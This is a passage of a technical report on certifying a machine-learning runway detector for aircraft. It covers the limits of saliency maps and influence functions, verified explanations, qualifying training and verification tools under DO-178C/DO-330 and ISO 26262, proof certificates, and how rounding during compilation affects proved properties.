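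The test can mislead because an image with a quarter of its pixels painted grey looks like nothing in the training set. Confidence may fall because the picture is strange, not because the missing pixels were important. A runway detector's confidence might instead stay high, since a grey patch on a green field looks rather like tarmac. The choice of colour also favours some methods. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) notes that a method that hides pixels with grey will do better when the test also uses grey.

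A variant called ROAR retrains the network after each removal, so that its training data includes the grey patches. This removes the main objection, but the score then applies to the retrained networks, not the one that will be used in flight.

### Maps that hardly depend on the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tried a more basic test. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and recomputed the saliency maps. A map that explains what the network learned should change completely. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method that produces sharp outlines, barely changed when the upper layers became random. Those outlines came largely from edges in the photograph. The Xplique paper cites this work as one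 of the reasons people have questioned attribution methods.

People may still find sharp outlines convincing. *DExT* (2022) presents a toolkit for explaining object detectors and compares several methods using numerical scores and human judgements. It found SmoothGrad combined with guided backpropagation to be the most trustworthy for every detector tested. Adebayo and colleagues tested classifiers, so guided backpropagation may behave differently in a detector. A team can check by randomising its detector's upper layers and comparing the maps before and after. Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the weights, and the map could still be wrong.

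### Whether maps help people find faults

Colin and colleagues ran one of the largest experiments on this question, with 1,150 people recruited online. The participants studied images together with a classifier's answers, and most also saw attribution maps. Each participant saw maps from only one method, and a control group saw maps unrelated to the classifier. The participants then had to predict the classifier's answers for new images without a map. Someone who has learned how the classifier works should be able to predict its mistakes too.

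Each of the three tasks used a different classifier. The first told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts struggle to tell apart. The third, a standard ImageNet classifier, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The scores below are the participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no maps.

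| Task | Methods that helped significantly | Irrelevant map |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | Grad-CAM 1.34, Occlusion 1.22, SmoothGrad 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Leaves | Saliency 1.13, SmoothGrad 1.13, Integrated Gradients 1.11 | 1.02 |
| Foxes | None (the best scored 1.00) | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM maps helped most with the biased classifier. In the last of three sessions, people who had seen the maps correctly predicted its answers 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those who had not. This is good evidence that the maps can reveal when a network relies on the wrong part of its input.

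The researchers suspect that the maps failed with the foxes because the highlighted parts of the two species look alike. Knowing that the classifier uses the ears does not help if nobody can tell which features of the ears it uses. A runway detector could have both kinds of fault. A map might well show that the detector relies on a terminal building, but it would probably not explain why the detector mistakes a taxiway for a runway, since both are long grey strips with painted lines.

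Concept-based explanations might fill this gap. Fel and colleagues report that CRAFT significantly improved people's predictions on two of the three tasks. But Colin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with artificial images in which no concept-based explanation helped people find the features a biased classifier relied on.

Deletion scores did not predict which maps helped people. Some of the least useful methods in the husky and leaf tasks had among the best deletion scores. A team therefore shouldn't choose a method by its deletion score alone, though six methods and three tasks are too few to establish that better deletion scores make maps less useful.

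The participants were members of the public who spent five to eight minutes on the task, so engineers who know their detector might do better. The experiment also measured whether people could predict a classifier's decisions, which is easier than finding and repairing a fault. The work was part of DEEL, which makes Xplique, so the researchers had little reason to understate the value of maps.

### Tracing a decision to training images

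Once a developer knows that the detector responds to a taxiway, the cause may be a handful of badly labelled training images. Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if one training image counted for more or less, without retraining the network. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. For a training image z and a test image t, the formula is

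influence(z, t) = −∇ℓ(t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ is the network's loss on an image, and ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the weights. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. According to *Targeted Fine-Tuning of DNN-Based Receivers via Influence Functions* (2025), a training image with negative influence reduces the loss on the test image, and one with positive influence increases it.

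Suppose a network has a single weight. On a training image the gradient is −3, so training on it pushes the weight up. On the test image the gradient is 2, so a lower weight would reduce the test loss. If the curvature is 4, the influence is −2 × (1/4) × (−3) = 1.5, which is positive, so the training image raises the test loss. With flatter curvature, it would move the weight further and raise the test loss more. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), removing one of N training images corresponds to multiplying the influence by −1/N. With 10,000 images, removing this one should lower the test loss by about 0.00015.

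To find labelling errors, the developer can take test images with carefully checked labels and list the training images that most worsen the network's predictions on them, or compute each training image's influence on itself. The network can usually fit a correctly labelled runway with the help of similar images, but it can fit a wrongly labelled corner only because that image was in the training set, so a large self-influence may indicate an error. IRT Saint Exupéry presents Influenciae, DEEL's library for these calculations, as a way to discover potentially problematic samples. *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) mentions another method, TracIn, for finding mislabelled data. TracIn avoids the Hessian by comparing gradients at several checkpoints saved during training.

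A correct but rare image also has a large self-influence. If the training set contains only one image of a runway in red desert, the program will probably flag it. Deleting it automatically would make the detector worse, so someone has to look at each flagged image. The method also misses errors that all the images share, such as a constant offset from the labelling program, because no single label stands out.

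### Why influence estimates are fragile

The formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. This is true of simple linear models, for which the estimates are usually accurate. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports tests on networks trained on datasets ranging from small tables to ImageNet. The accuracy of the estimates depended strongly on the network's design, depth and width, and on the techniques used to prevent overfitting.

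A deep network's loss has many valleys and flat directions. The curvature is zero in a flat direction, so the formula divides by zero. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that the Hessian of a neural network therefore has no inverse, and that even approximations require a lot of computation for large networks. A small detector with three million weights has a Hessian with nine trillion entries, which would fill 36 terabytes at four bytes each.

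To avoid dividing by a value near zero, programs usually add a small constant to the curvature, but the result can depend heavily on that constant. If the true curvature is 0.001, raising the constant from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the estimate about nine times smaller. Changing the constant affects some directions more than others, so it can also reorder the images on the list.

A team can test on its own data whether the list is useful. It could deliberately mislabel 200 of 10,000 training images, retrain the detector and review the 500 images with the largest self-influence. Reviewing 500 random images would find about 10 of the 200 errors. If reviewing the listed images finds 150, the list saves a lot of work, even if the individual estimates are inaccurate.

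### Formally verified explanations

Some researchers respond to these doubts by proving which pixels an answer depends on. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) argue that safety-critical systems need guarantees that gradient-based maps cannot give. A verified explanation is a set of pixels that, if held fixed, provably prevents any change of up to ε in the other pixels from altering the network's answer. Ideally the set is minimal, so that freeing any one of its pixels would allow the answer to change.

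A small network that classifies breast tumours from nine measurements illustrates the method. The program frees the measurements one by one, letting their values vary, and uses a verifier to check each time whether the network's answer could change. The verifier proves that the first five can all vary together without changing the answer. When the sixth is also freed, the verifier finds values that change the answer, so the sixth belongs to the explanation and stays fixed from then on. The verifier runs out of time on the seventh.

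The standard method adds the seventh measurement to the explanation as a precaution, although it may be irrelevant. Its final explanation contains measurements six, seven and nine, but the verifier found a counterexample only for the sixth. De Palma and colleagues instead label the seventh "unknown" and let it keep varying, which allows the verifier to find counterexamples for both the eighth and the ninth. The developer learns that six, eight and nine can change the answer and that seven is undecided.

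The researchers call this a verifier-optimal explanation, because it depends on what a particular verifier can settle in the time allowed. Their program, FaVeX, also reuses work from one question to the next. On small networks it computed standard explanations up to 16 times faster than an earlier search method. The table gives average results for larger networks, with a limit of 60 seconds per question.

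| Network | Images | Time, standard | Time, verifier-optimal | Pixels with a counterexample | Unknown pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, about 25,000 ReLUs | Handwritten digits | 45 minutes | 10 minutes | 160 | 94 |
| 3 layers, about 25,000 ReLUs | CIFAR-10 | 2.5 hours | 19 minutes | 210 | 252 |
| 7 layers, about 230,000 ReLUs | Handwritten digits | 4 hours | 74 minutes | 207 | 249 |
| 7 layers, about 230,000 ReLUs | CIFAR-10 | 7.1 hours | 109 minutes | 467 | 266 |

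Even after hours of computing, the verifier had not found a counterexample for any pixel in the standard explanations. The new definition is a clear improvement, but the averages cover only ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger one. For digits on the larger network, the explanation still covers 58% of the picture. It also depends on the order in which the program frees the pixels, with four orders giving average sizes from 429 to 552 pixels on the same images.

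These pictures are much smaller than a landing camera's. An image from LARD 2 has over a million pixels, and checking them one at a time, at up to a minute each, could take two years. A team could free square patches of 32 by 32 pixels, which would need only 1,024 questions and at most 17 hours, but each question would be harder for the verifier. De Palma and colleagues also used classifiers trained to be easy to verify, and a team would first have to extend the definition from classifiers to bounding boxes.

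Verified explanations have limits besides speed. Like other robustness proofs, the proof behind a verified explanation does not cover fog that changes pixels by more than ε. It also does not show that the network relies on the right features. If a detector recognises an airport by its terminal building, a verified explanation would prove that dependence, but an engineer would still have to decide whether it is a fault.

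### Debugging or proof of safety

The evidence supports using these methods for debugging, because a developer can check each suggestion independently. Suppose several maps indicate that the detector relies on the taxiway beside the runway. The developer can render 1,000 test scenes with the taxiway and again with grass in its place. If the detector misses 4 runways in the original scenes and 60 in the altered ones, the fault is real, whether or not the maps were accurate. Similarly, a person can check an image flagged by influence functions to see whether the corner is in the wrong place.

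An assessor who receives 300 sensible-looking maps is in a weaker position. Even if the images were a random sample and a reviewer could spot every fault from a map, 300 clean results would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of images have a problem, but the permitted rate for the first network is 4 in 100,000 approaches. The fox experiment suggests that reviewers would miss some faults, and guided backpropagation shows that a map can look sensible for reasons unrelated to what the network learned.

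Verified explanations could support a narrow claim, for example that small changes to the sky cannot alter the answer on a particular image, but they are currently practical only for small classifiers. The current evidence therefore fits Durand and colleagues' view that explanations belong in debugging and not in the certification argument. Developers can still put the results of debugging into the safety case, such as the corrected labels and the tests with and without the taxiway, which an assessor can check without trusting any map.

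## Getting a research tool's output accepted as evidence

An assessor can check a corrected label without trusting the tool that flagged it, but a proof is harder to check. If a verifier reports that no change of two grey levels can move the runway box by more than three pixels, nobody can confirm this by hand or by testing a few thousand altered images. The team is relying on the verifier, so the authority will want evidence that it works.

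### When a tool needs qualification

DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified when it replaces, shortens or automates an activity that the standard demands and nobody verifies its output separately. A companion standard, DO-330, describes how to qualify the tool. In *AC 20-115D* (2017), the FAA accepts both documents as one way to comply, and EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* closely matches it.

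Many tools need no qualification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two bodies that publish these standards, gives the compiler as an example in *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020). A compiler could easily insert an error, but it needs no qualification because engineers test the program it produces. A tool that contributes to no objective is also exempt, so a team that uses Xplique only to look for bugs does not have to qualify it.

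*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) explains that, for both aviation and cars, the user of a tool is responsible for its qualification, which applies to only one project. DEEL therefore could not release a version of Puncc that manufacturers could use without qualifying it themselves. It could only supply documents and tests to help each manufacturer do so.

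### The aviation criteria and levels

DO-178C sorts tools by the harm they could do:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. The usual example is a program that generates code.
2. The tool performs a check and could miss an error, and the team also uses the result to justify dropping a different check or development step.
3. The tool could miss an error, and the team claims credit only for the check that the tool performs.

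The criterion and the software's assurance level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification*, a briefing from the testing-tool vendor LDRA, sets them out as follows.

| What the tool could do | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
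| Miss an error, with another check dropped (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no other check dropped (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A tool at tool qualification level 1 (TQL-1) must meet 76 objectives, while one at TQL-5 must meet only 14. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, most tools are at TQL-5, where the team treats the tool as a black box and needs no evidence of how it was developed.

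Whether criterion 2 or 3 applies depends on what the team claims. Suppose a verifier proves that slight noise cannot move the runway box far. Criterion 3 applies if the team claims only the stability objective, but criterion 2 applies if it also cancels some of its planned tests on noisy images. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that DO-178C relies on several successive checks to catch errors, and a criterion 2 claim removes one of them. Criterion 2 therefore requires more rigour at levels A and B, but at level C both criteria lead to TQL-5.

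### The car scheme

An engineer working to ISO 26262 first assesses tool impact (TI). A tool is TI1 if a malfunction could not introduce or hide an error in a safety-related part, and TI2 otherwise. The engineer then rates confidence that the team would prevent or notice a malfunction, from TD1 (high) to TD3 (low). The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
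| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For the other two levels, the standard offers four methods: showing that the tool has worked well in past use, assessing how its makers developed it, validating it with tests, and using a tool whose makers followed a safety standard. It recommends the last two more strongly for functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

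The car scheme gives credit for partial detection of tool faults, whereas the aviation scheme mainly distinguishes between verified and unverified outputs. This difference matters for neural networks because tests of a trained network will expose many but not all faults in the training software.

### Four tools for a level C runway detector

The levels below come from applying the published criteria. An applicant would have to agree on the levels with the authority, which might interpret the criteria differently.

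PyTorch produces weights that run on the aircraft, so criterion 1 applies and the tool qualification level is TQL-3. The team can avoid qualifying PyTorch by verifying the weights independently. Nobody can review three million weights, so in practice the team tests the frozen network. EASA's process allows this because only applicants who claim credit for the training process must qualify the training software. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) also argue, in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, that training code finishes running before the flight, so engineers should record its version and verify what it produced.

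However, the tests must not depend on PyTorch. If its image-resizing function shifts every picture by half a pixel, a team that resizes the test images with the same function will see good scores, and the error will appear only on the aircraft, where different code does the resizing. Using PyTorch to compute the test scores counts as a check, so criterion 3 applies and the level is TQL-5. Repeating the tests on the flight computer and scoring them with separate software removes the dependence on PyTorch.

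A script that labels images by projecting runway corners into them can produce both training and test labels. Training labels shape the network, so if the authority regards training data as software requirements, as some researchers propose, a script that writes them falls under criterion 1 and needs TQL-3. Test labels cannot change the network, but wrong ones can hide its errors, so a script that writes only test labels falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. A script that writes both can introduce an error and also hide it, so the team should plan for TQL-3 or label the test images by another method. Checking a random sample by hand also helps. If 3,000 randomly chosen labels are all correct, the team can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the labels are wrong. This does not verify every label, so the authority would have to accept sampling.

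A robustness verifier such as α,β-CROWN cannot alter the network, so it comes under criterion 2 or 3. At level C both give TQL-5.

The margin a conformal library computes goes into the aircraft, unlike the output of a tool used only for checking. If the software widens every box by 8.8 pixels because Puncc produced that number, criterion 1 applies and the level is TQL-3. The team can avoid this by having someone else sort the same 1,000 calibration errors and pick the 976th smallest for each edge, which takes a few lines of code. If the team uses the library only to report how often the boxes contained the runway, the library needs TQL-5 at most.

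| Tool and use | Criterion | Level if nobody checks the output | Check that could remove the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, to train the network | 1 | TQL-3 | Independent tests of the frozen network |
| PyTorch, to compute test scores | 3 | TQL-5 | Scores from separate software |
| Script for training labels | 1 | TQL-3 | Tests against labels from another method |
| Script for test labels | 3 | TQL-5 | A second, independent labelling |
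| Robustness verifier | 2 or 3 | TQL-5 | A separate check of each proof |
| Conformal library, to set a margin | 1 | TQL-3 | Recomputing the margin |

In a car project, all six uses would count as TI2, and the tool confidence level would depend on the check in the last column. Recomputing a conformal margin gives high confidence of noticing a mistake, so that use would be rated TCL1. Testing a trained network might give only medium confidence of noticing a mistake made by the training framework, which would then be rated TCL2.

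### Where the old criteria fit badly

The criteria work best when a tool's correct output can be defined in advance. In Pothon's description, a code generator's requirements list the rules for translating a model into code, and qualification gives confidence that everything in the model is in the code. A training framework has no such rules. Two runs that differ only in their random seed produce different weights, and both sets may be acceptable. Qualifying PyTorch could show that it computes gradients correctly, but a network trained with correct gradients can still fail to detect runways.

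The Forum for Aeronautical Software states that tools used to build or verify a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 also need qualification, unless someone verifies their output. If PyTorch were qualified at TQL-3, this could include compilers and much of the software that checks the framework. A team that wants credit for training would probably spend far more on this qualification than on testing the finished network.

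The qualification criteria are stricter for tools that label training data than for tools that label test data, which need only TQL-5. This puts the effort in the wrong place, because a good test set could reveal the damage from a faulty training label, but there may be no later test to expose a faulty test label. Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development*, propose extending the criteria to cover tools for data management and training.

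### What qualification demands and what libraries supply

Pothon points out that the TQL-5 objectives require no data from the tool's developer, so a team could qualify an open library without help from the laboratory that wrote it. The table compares the main requirements with what a research library usually offers.

| Demand at TQL-5 | Typical research library | What the team must add |
|---|---|---|
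| Operational requirements that state what this project needs from the tool | Tutorials and descriptions of functions | A precise statement of use, such as the network design, property and input range |
| Tests against those requirements on the team's own computers | Tests of single functions, run on the developers' computers | Problems with known answers that resemble the runway detector |
| Validation that the requirements cover the credit claimed | Nothing | A review by someone who knows the certification plan |
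| Configuration control | A public repository with a history of changes | An archived copy of the library and everything it installs |
| A frozen version | Frequent releases, or none at all | One identified version for the whole analysis |
| Analysis of known defects | A public list of problem reports, often unsorted | A judgement on whether each report affects this use |
| Quality assurance | Informal review of changes | A record that the team followed its approved plan |

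A library that no longer changes is easy to freeze, but its defect list may be out of date because users have stopped reporting problems.

The requirements need to cover only the functions the team will use. For a verifier, the most important requirement is that it never report a proof when a counterexample exists. The team could test this on 300 small networks with planted counterexamples, the idea behind SoundnessBench. If the verifier reports no false proofs, the team can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar problems is below 1%. This may satisfy TQL-5, but it is modest support for a tool that people trust because its proofs are supposed to be certain. Ordinary test problems would also be unlikely to trigger the rounding errors that Jia and Rinard exploited.

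TQL-4, which applies to criterion 2 tools at levels A and B, requires a description of every function in the tool and more detail about its architecture. Research libraries seldom have these documents. Pothon suggests that a team without them can first qualify the tool at TQL-5, claiming less for it, and then use a record of its performance in service to support a move to TQL-4.

A second aircraft programme must qualify the tool again, but it can reuse much of the work if the version, requirements and environment are the same. After a workstation upgrade, the team may only need to repeat its own tests and analysis, without involving the developer.

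### Checking the output by other means

Checking the tool's output separately usually takes the least work, provided the check covers everything the tool was supposed to establish. If an attack from ART finds an image on which the detector fails, an engineer can confirm the failure by running the detector on that image. But the engineer has nothing to check if the attack finds no such image, or if a verifier outputs only the word "robust".

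The checking program can be a qualified tool. Pothon lists the conditions: the qualified tool must cover every objective that applies to the output, its settings must suit the task, and the unqualified tool must not interfere with it. A single mistake must also not affect both tools. For example, if both use the same library to read the network file, a fault in that library could cause errors in both.

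A team could run two verifiers and accept only the results on which they agree. The Forum for Aeronautical Software concluded in *FTP1018 DO-330/ED-215 Section 11.5 Dissimilar Tools* (2017) that using two dissimilar tools does not replace qualification, but does affect whether the team needs it and at what level. The team must then meet the objectives for that level. The Forum could not agree on more detailed advice and withdrew the proposal. Pothon then wrote a paper of use cases, which he presents as his own opinion.

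The team would therefore have to justify the arrangement to the authority. Two verifiers built on auto_LiRPA could share its errors, and even two with no common code might both treat arithmetic as exact and miss a failure caused by rounding. The team would also lose any result that only one tool can reach. For example, requiring ACT and α,β-CROWN to agree on the 2026 competition's 200 transformer problems would leave at most 123 proofs.

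### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can instead record its proof in a file, called a proof certificate, that a much simpler program can check. In the tiny network used earlier to explain verification, the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the verifier must prove that the score y stays above 0. The certificate splits the problem into two cases and assumes the opposite, y ≤ 0, in each.

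In the first case z₂ is negative or zero, so y = x₁ + x₂ + 3. The certificate tells the checker to add three inequalities:

x₁ + x₂ + 3 ≤ 0

−x₁ ≤ 1

−x₂ ≤ 1

The sum is 3 ≤ 2, which is false, so y cannot be 0 or less. In the second case z₂ is positive and y = 2x₂ + 3. Adding 2x₂ + 3 ≤ 0 to twice the last inequality gives 3 ≤ 2 again. The checker also confirms that z₁ is always positive and that the two cases cover every possible input.

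Finding the right cases and multipliers takes a large, heavily optimised program, but a short program can check them using only addition, multiplication and comparison of exact fractions. A bug in the verifier then produces a certificate that fails the check, so the team has to qualify only the checker.

Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) examined for NASA whether a team could qualify a certificate checker under DO-330 instead of the model checker that produced the proof. A model checker explores the possible states of ordinary software, so their study does not show that the method works for large neural networks. Marabou can produce certificates for networks with ReLUs, so it is a natural starting point for a trial.

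The main technical drawback is the size of the certificate. At 100 bytes per case, the certificate for a proof with a billion cases would fill 100 gigabytes. The checker also needs its own parser for the network and the property. If it relies on the verifier's parser and that parser drops a layer, the proof will be correct for the wrong network. A certificate in exact arithmetic also does not show whether rounding on the flight computer could change the answer.

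### Qualifying a small core or buying a kit

A team can also qualify less software. DO-330 allows different functions of one tool to be treated differently, but above TQL-5 the team must show that the less trusted functions cannot corrupt the others. For a conformal library, it may be simpler to rewrite the sorting step in-house and keep Puncc for experiments. For a verifier, the team would still have to qualify the code that computes bounds and the code that tracks cases, which is most of the difficult part, so this option suits small statistical calculations better than formal proof.

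Commercial vendors sell qualification kits. According to MathWorks' *Tool Qualification*, the company's kit contains plans, operational requirements, test cases and procedures, and, where formal methods apply, references on their soundness. MathWorks licenses it separately from the tools. The kit saves the team much of the writing, but the team must still show that it matches their own use. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software (2020), vendors develop such tools without knowing a particular customer's needs. The vendor therefore writes general requirements, and the customer adds those specific to the project. Before paying, a runway team should ask whether the kit covers neural-network functions by name, since a kit for checking ordinary code would not help.

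### Qualification trials for formal tools

NASA also funded a trial of tool qualification, because developers had rarely qualified formal methods tools. Between 2014 and 2016, Kestrel Technology and its partners simulated the DO-330 process for two tools, Java PathFinder and CodeHawk. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes the study and makes the case material public. A team preparing to qualify a neural-network verifier could use these documents as a model for its own. However, both tools analyse ordinary programs, and no authority had to approve the result.

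### The runway sign classifier

The most detailed attempt to fit a neural network into the existing software rules concerns a camera that reads airport signs. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel) covers a level D version, which only gives the pilot information. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a level C version built with two networks and a monitor. It is level C because it could warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft were about to cross a holding line without permission.

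The researchers made the two networks as different as they could. One is a YOLOv2 detector written in MATLAB and trained on images from the FlightGear simulator. The other is a Faster R-CNN detector written in Python and trained on images from X-Plane. Different people developed them. The monitor passes on the first network's answer only if both networks name the same sign and their boxes overlap by at least 0.32. They chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time.

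They then went through 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. They report meeting 14 directly. Four others concern the executable code, and they report covering those by testing the network model instead. They used the architecture to justify the other five, which include tracing the network's design to requirements and measuring how much of the network the tests cover. Those two problems had led researchers to doubt DO-178C.

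The architecture reduces the risk from errors that only one network makes, but it does not make either network traceable. An overlap of 0.32 is also a weak test of position. If the first network's box covered only a third of the sign and the second network's box was perfect, the monitor would accept the first box. For a runway detector, such a box could cut two-thirds of the runway from the crop.

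The researchers argue that each network needs only level D because the pair provides level C. But according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not let applicants use the surrounding system to justify a lower level for a network. An applicant would have to persuade the agency to make an exception.

The project's custom tool, DataTrace, may be easier to reuse. Engineers tag each image with the data requirements it satisfies, such as "fog" or "dawn". DataTrace links the tags to the requirements database and counts the images for each. One published table covers 552 images, only 48 of them in snow. The counts for its four weather tags add up to 480, so 72 images appear to have no weather tag. A reviewer would struggle to notice such a gap by opening image files. The researchers left qualifying the tool to future work. At level C it would probably need TQL-5, because it could fail to reveal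 missing data but could not change the network.

They stored the images with DVC, an open-source extension to the version-control program Git. DVC keeps large files on a server while Git tracks a small text reference to each one. This provides part of the traceable history that the research libraries all lack.

### A certification score for a level D detector

Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, tried to automate more of the work. Their example is a YOLOv8 network that recognises military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft. Programs check the dataset, accuracy and robustness, while people review matters such as usability. The method turns the results into a score for each activity and combines them:

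S = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + …

Each S is a score out of 100, and each w is its weight. A total of 90 or more counts as "optimal assurance", and a total below 60 is insufficient. In the trial, the checks found missing information about lighting and weather, worse detection in noisy images, and no proper process for approving updates after certification.

Those findings are useful, but the total score could mislead an authority. If an activity weighted at 10% scored zero and everything else scored 100, the system would still reach "optimal assurance". But the FAA tells applicants to satisfy all the objectives for their software level. The checks could support an application if the team reported each one separately.

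### Whether thorough testing is enough

Engineers who want to certify products soon tend to argue that the existing software process can work if they test the final network thoroughly. Durand and colleagues at Xwing make this case most clearly. They would judge a network by its measured performance, so they consider the final model and a protected test set sufficient for certification. They see records of the training data and process as good practice, but think these may matter less to the certification authority.

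Their own runway data show how much such an argument depends on simulation. The protected set contains 3,488 real images from only nine flights. If each flight had one approach and the detector made no mistakes, the team could state with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than 28% of approaches. To estimate lower failure rates, the engineers use an algorithm that chooses informative test points in a simulator and fits a statistical model of where the detector fails. In the published example, it ran 33 times and varied only distance and approach angle. The estimate will not include failures that depend on a wet runway unless the engineers add that parameter, and its accuracy depends on the simulator's accuracy.

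The opposing view is that testing cannot replace the ability to trace and review a design. Dmitriev and colleagues (2021) accept the existing rules at level D but conclude that testing the model does not solve the traceability and coverage problems at higher levels. The survey *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) likewise finds that learning from data undermines the usual safety argument. Delseny and colleagues note that the aviation standards predate mature machine learning, and they propose changing the development process. EASA agrees at least in part, since it considers an estimated failure probability necessary but not sufficient, as Durand and colleagues acknowledge.

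These critics rely mainly on a close reading of the standards, not on cases where a well-tested network later failed in service. Their strongest point is that nobody has a good way to tell when testing is complete. Code coverage does not reveal gaps in a network's tests, so a detector could pass every test and still respond wrongly to a rare pattern of markings.

The lower the required failure rate, the more testing it takes to demonstrate. Xwing's cargo airline flies about 400 times a week. At that pace, the 30,000 faultless approaches needed for a level C target of 10⁻⁴ would take about a year and a half. A target of 10⁻⁹, typical of level A, would need three billion approaches, or more than 140,000 years. Direct testing can therefore support a failure-rate claim for a level C runway detector, but is not feasible for a level A system. Even for level C, the authority will probably also want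 evidence about the data and design.

Both sides depend on correct test labels and scoring software, so a level C team with a limited budget should check or qualify those before it considers qualifying PyTorch.

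## Turning the trained model into code that can be certified

Even if the labels and scoring software are correct, tests on a workstation don't cover the program that will run on the aircraft. The team trained and analysed its runway detector in Python on a graphics processor. The aircraft needs compiled code that runs on an approved computer, fits in a fixed amount of memory and always finishes in time. Several tools convert the network into that code, and each can change the network's results.

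### From Python to the flight computer

The team first exports the PyTorch network to ONNX, an open file format that stores the weights and a graph of operators, such as convolution and addition. The converter must translate every PyTorch operation into an ONNX equivalent. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (2023) analysed 200 reported problems with ONNX converters for PyTorch and TensorFlow. About three quarters of the defects arose in this translation, and a third of the reported failures involved a model that computed the wrong function. *TorchLean* (2026), which describes networks in the proof language Lean, lists common causes of such errors, including padding conventions, mismatched preprocessing and layers left in training mode.

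The next tool can also misread a correct file. In September 2026, DatTran reported on STMicroelectronics' user forum (*X-CUBE-AI 10.2.1 / ST Edge AI Core 2.2.0*) that the company's importer ignored the spacing between a convolution's weights, so a layer that should have returned 80 values returned 86. The wrong length made this error easy to notice, but an importer that padded the wrong side of an image could shift the runway and still return the right number of values.

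An optimiser then rewrites the graph to make it faster. For example, instead of multiplying by w and then by s, it can multiply once by a stored value of w × s. The result is the same in exact arithmetic, but the rounding happens in different places. Aidge, an open-source platform for running networks on small computers, has three levels of optimisation. Level 0 keeps the network trainable, level 1 is meant to preserve accuracy, and level 2 allows the results to diverge in order to gain speed.

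Storing the weights at lower precision saves memory. A detector with three million weights takes 12 megabytes in the usual 32-bit format and 3 megabytes as 8-bit integers. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, 8-bit integers represent them in steps of about 0.008, so rounding can change each weight by up to 0.004.

The compiler that turns C code into machine instructions can change the arithmetic again. It may merge x × y + z into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice, or keep an intermediate result in a register that holds extra digits. When the detector runs, the camera software may resize the image differently than in training, and other programs may slow the detector down by competing for memory.

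### What rounding does to proved results

In 32-bit arithmetic the order of additions matters, as in the earlier example where (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gave 0 instead of 1. Each layer of a network adds thousands of products. A graphics processor adds them in parallel groups, while simple C code adds them one after another. The results usually differ only slightly because the products are of similar size, but the two programs do not compute exactly the same function.

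A result proved on the original network can still hold for the aircraft's program, in a slightly weaker form. Suppose a verifier proved that permitted noise cannot move an edge of the runway box by more than 3 pixels. Call the analysed network f and the aircraft's program h, and suppose their outputs never differ by more than ε. Then

|h(x′) − h(x)| ≤ |h(x′) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f(x) − h(x)| ≤ ε + 3 + ε

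If ε is 0.01 pixels, the limit for the aircraft's program is 3.02 pixels. A classifier's answer stays the same if the winning score leads by more than 2ε. For a conformal margin, the team must either add ε to each edge or recompute the margin from the flight computer's outputs.

ε must hold for every image the proof covers, but a test measures it only for the images tried. A guaranteed limit exists, but it is much looser. Adding n numbers in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives an error of at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 10, the limit is about 0.0006, and later layers can amplify the error.

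### Semantic preservation

Semantic preservation is the requirement that the code on the target computer computes the same function as the verified network. It is difficult to decide how close the two must be to count as the same. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, base their proposed definition on the network's purpose. The program on the aircraft preserves the semantics if it implements the model's description and, when compared with the true answers, passes every check that the trained network passed.

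Their method has five steps:

1. The designers list each performance measure M and its acceptable limit R.
2. They make sure the trained network beats each limit with some room to spare, called the budget g.
3. The implementation engineers convert each budget into a margin ε, the largest difference in output that cannot use up the budget. The smallest ε applies.
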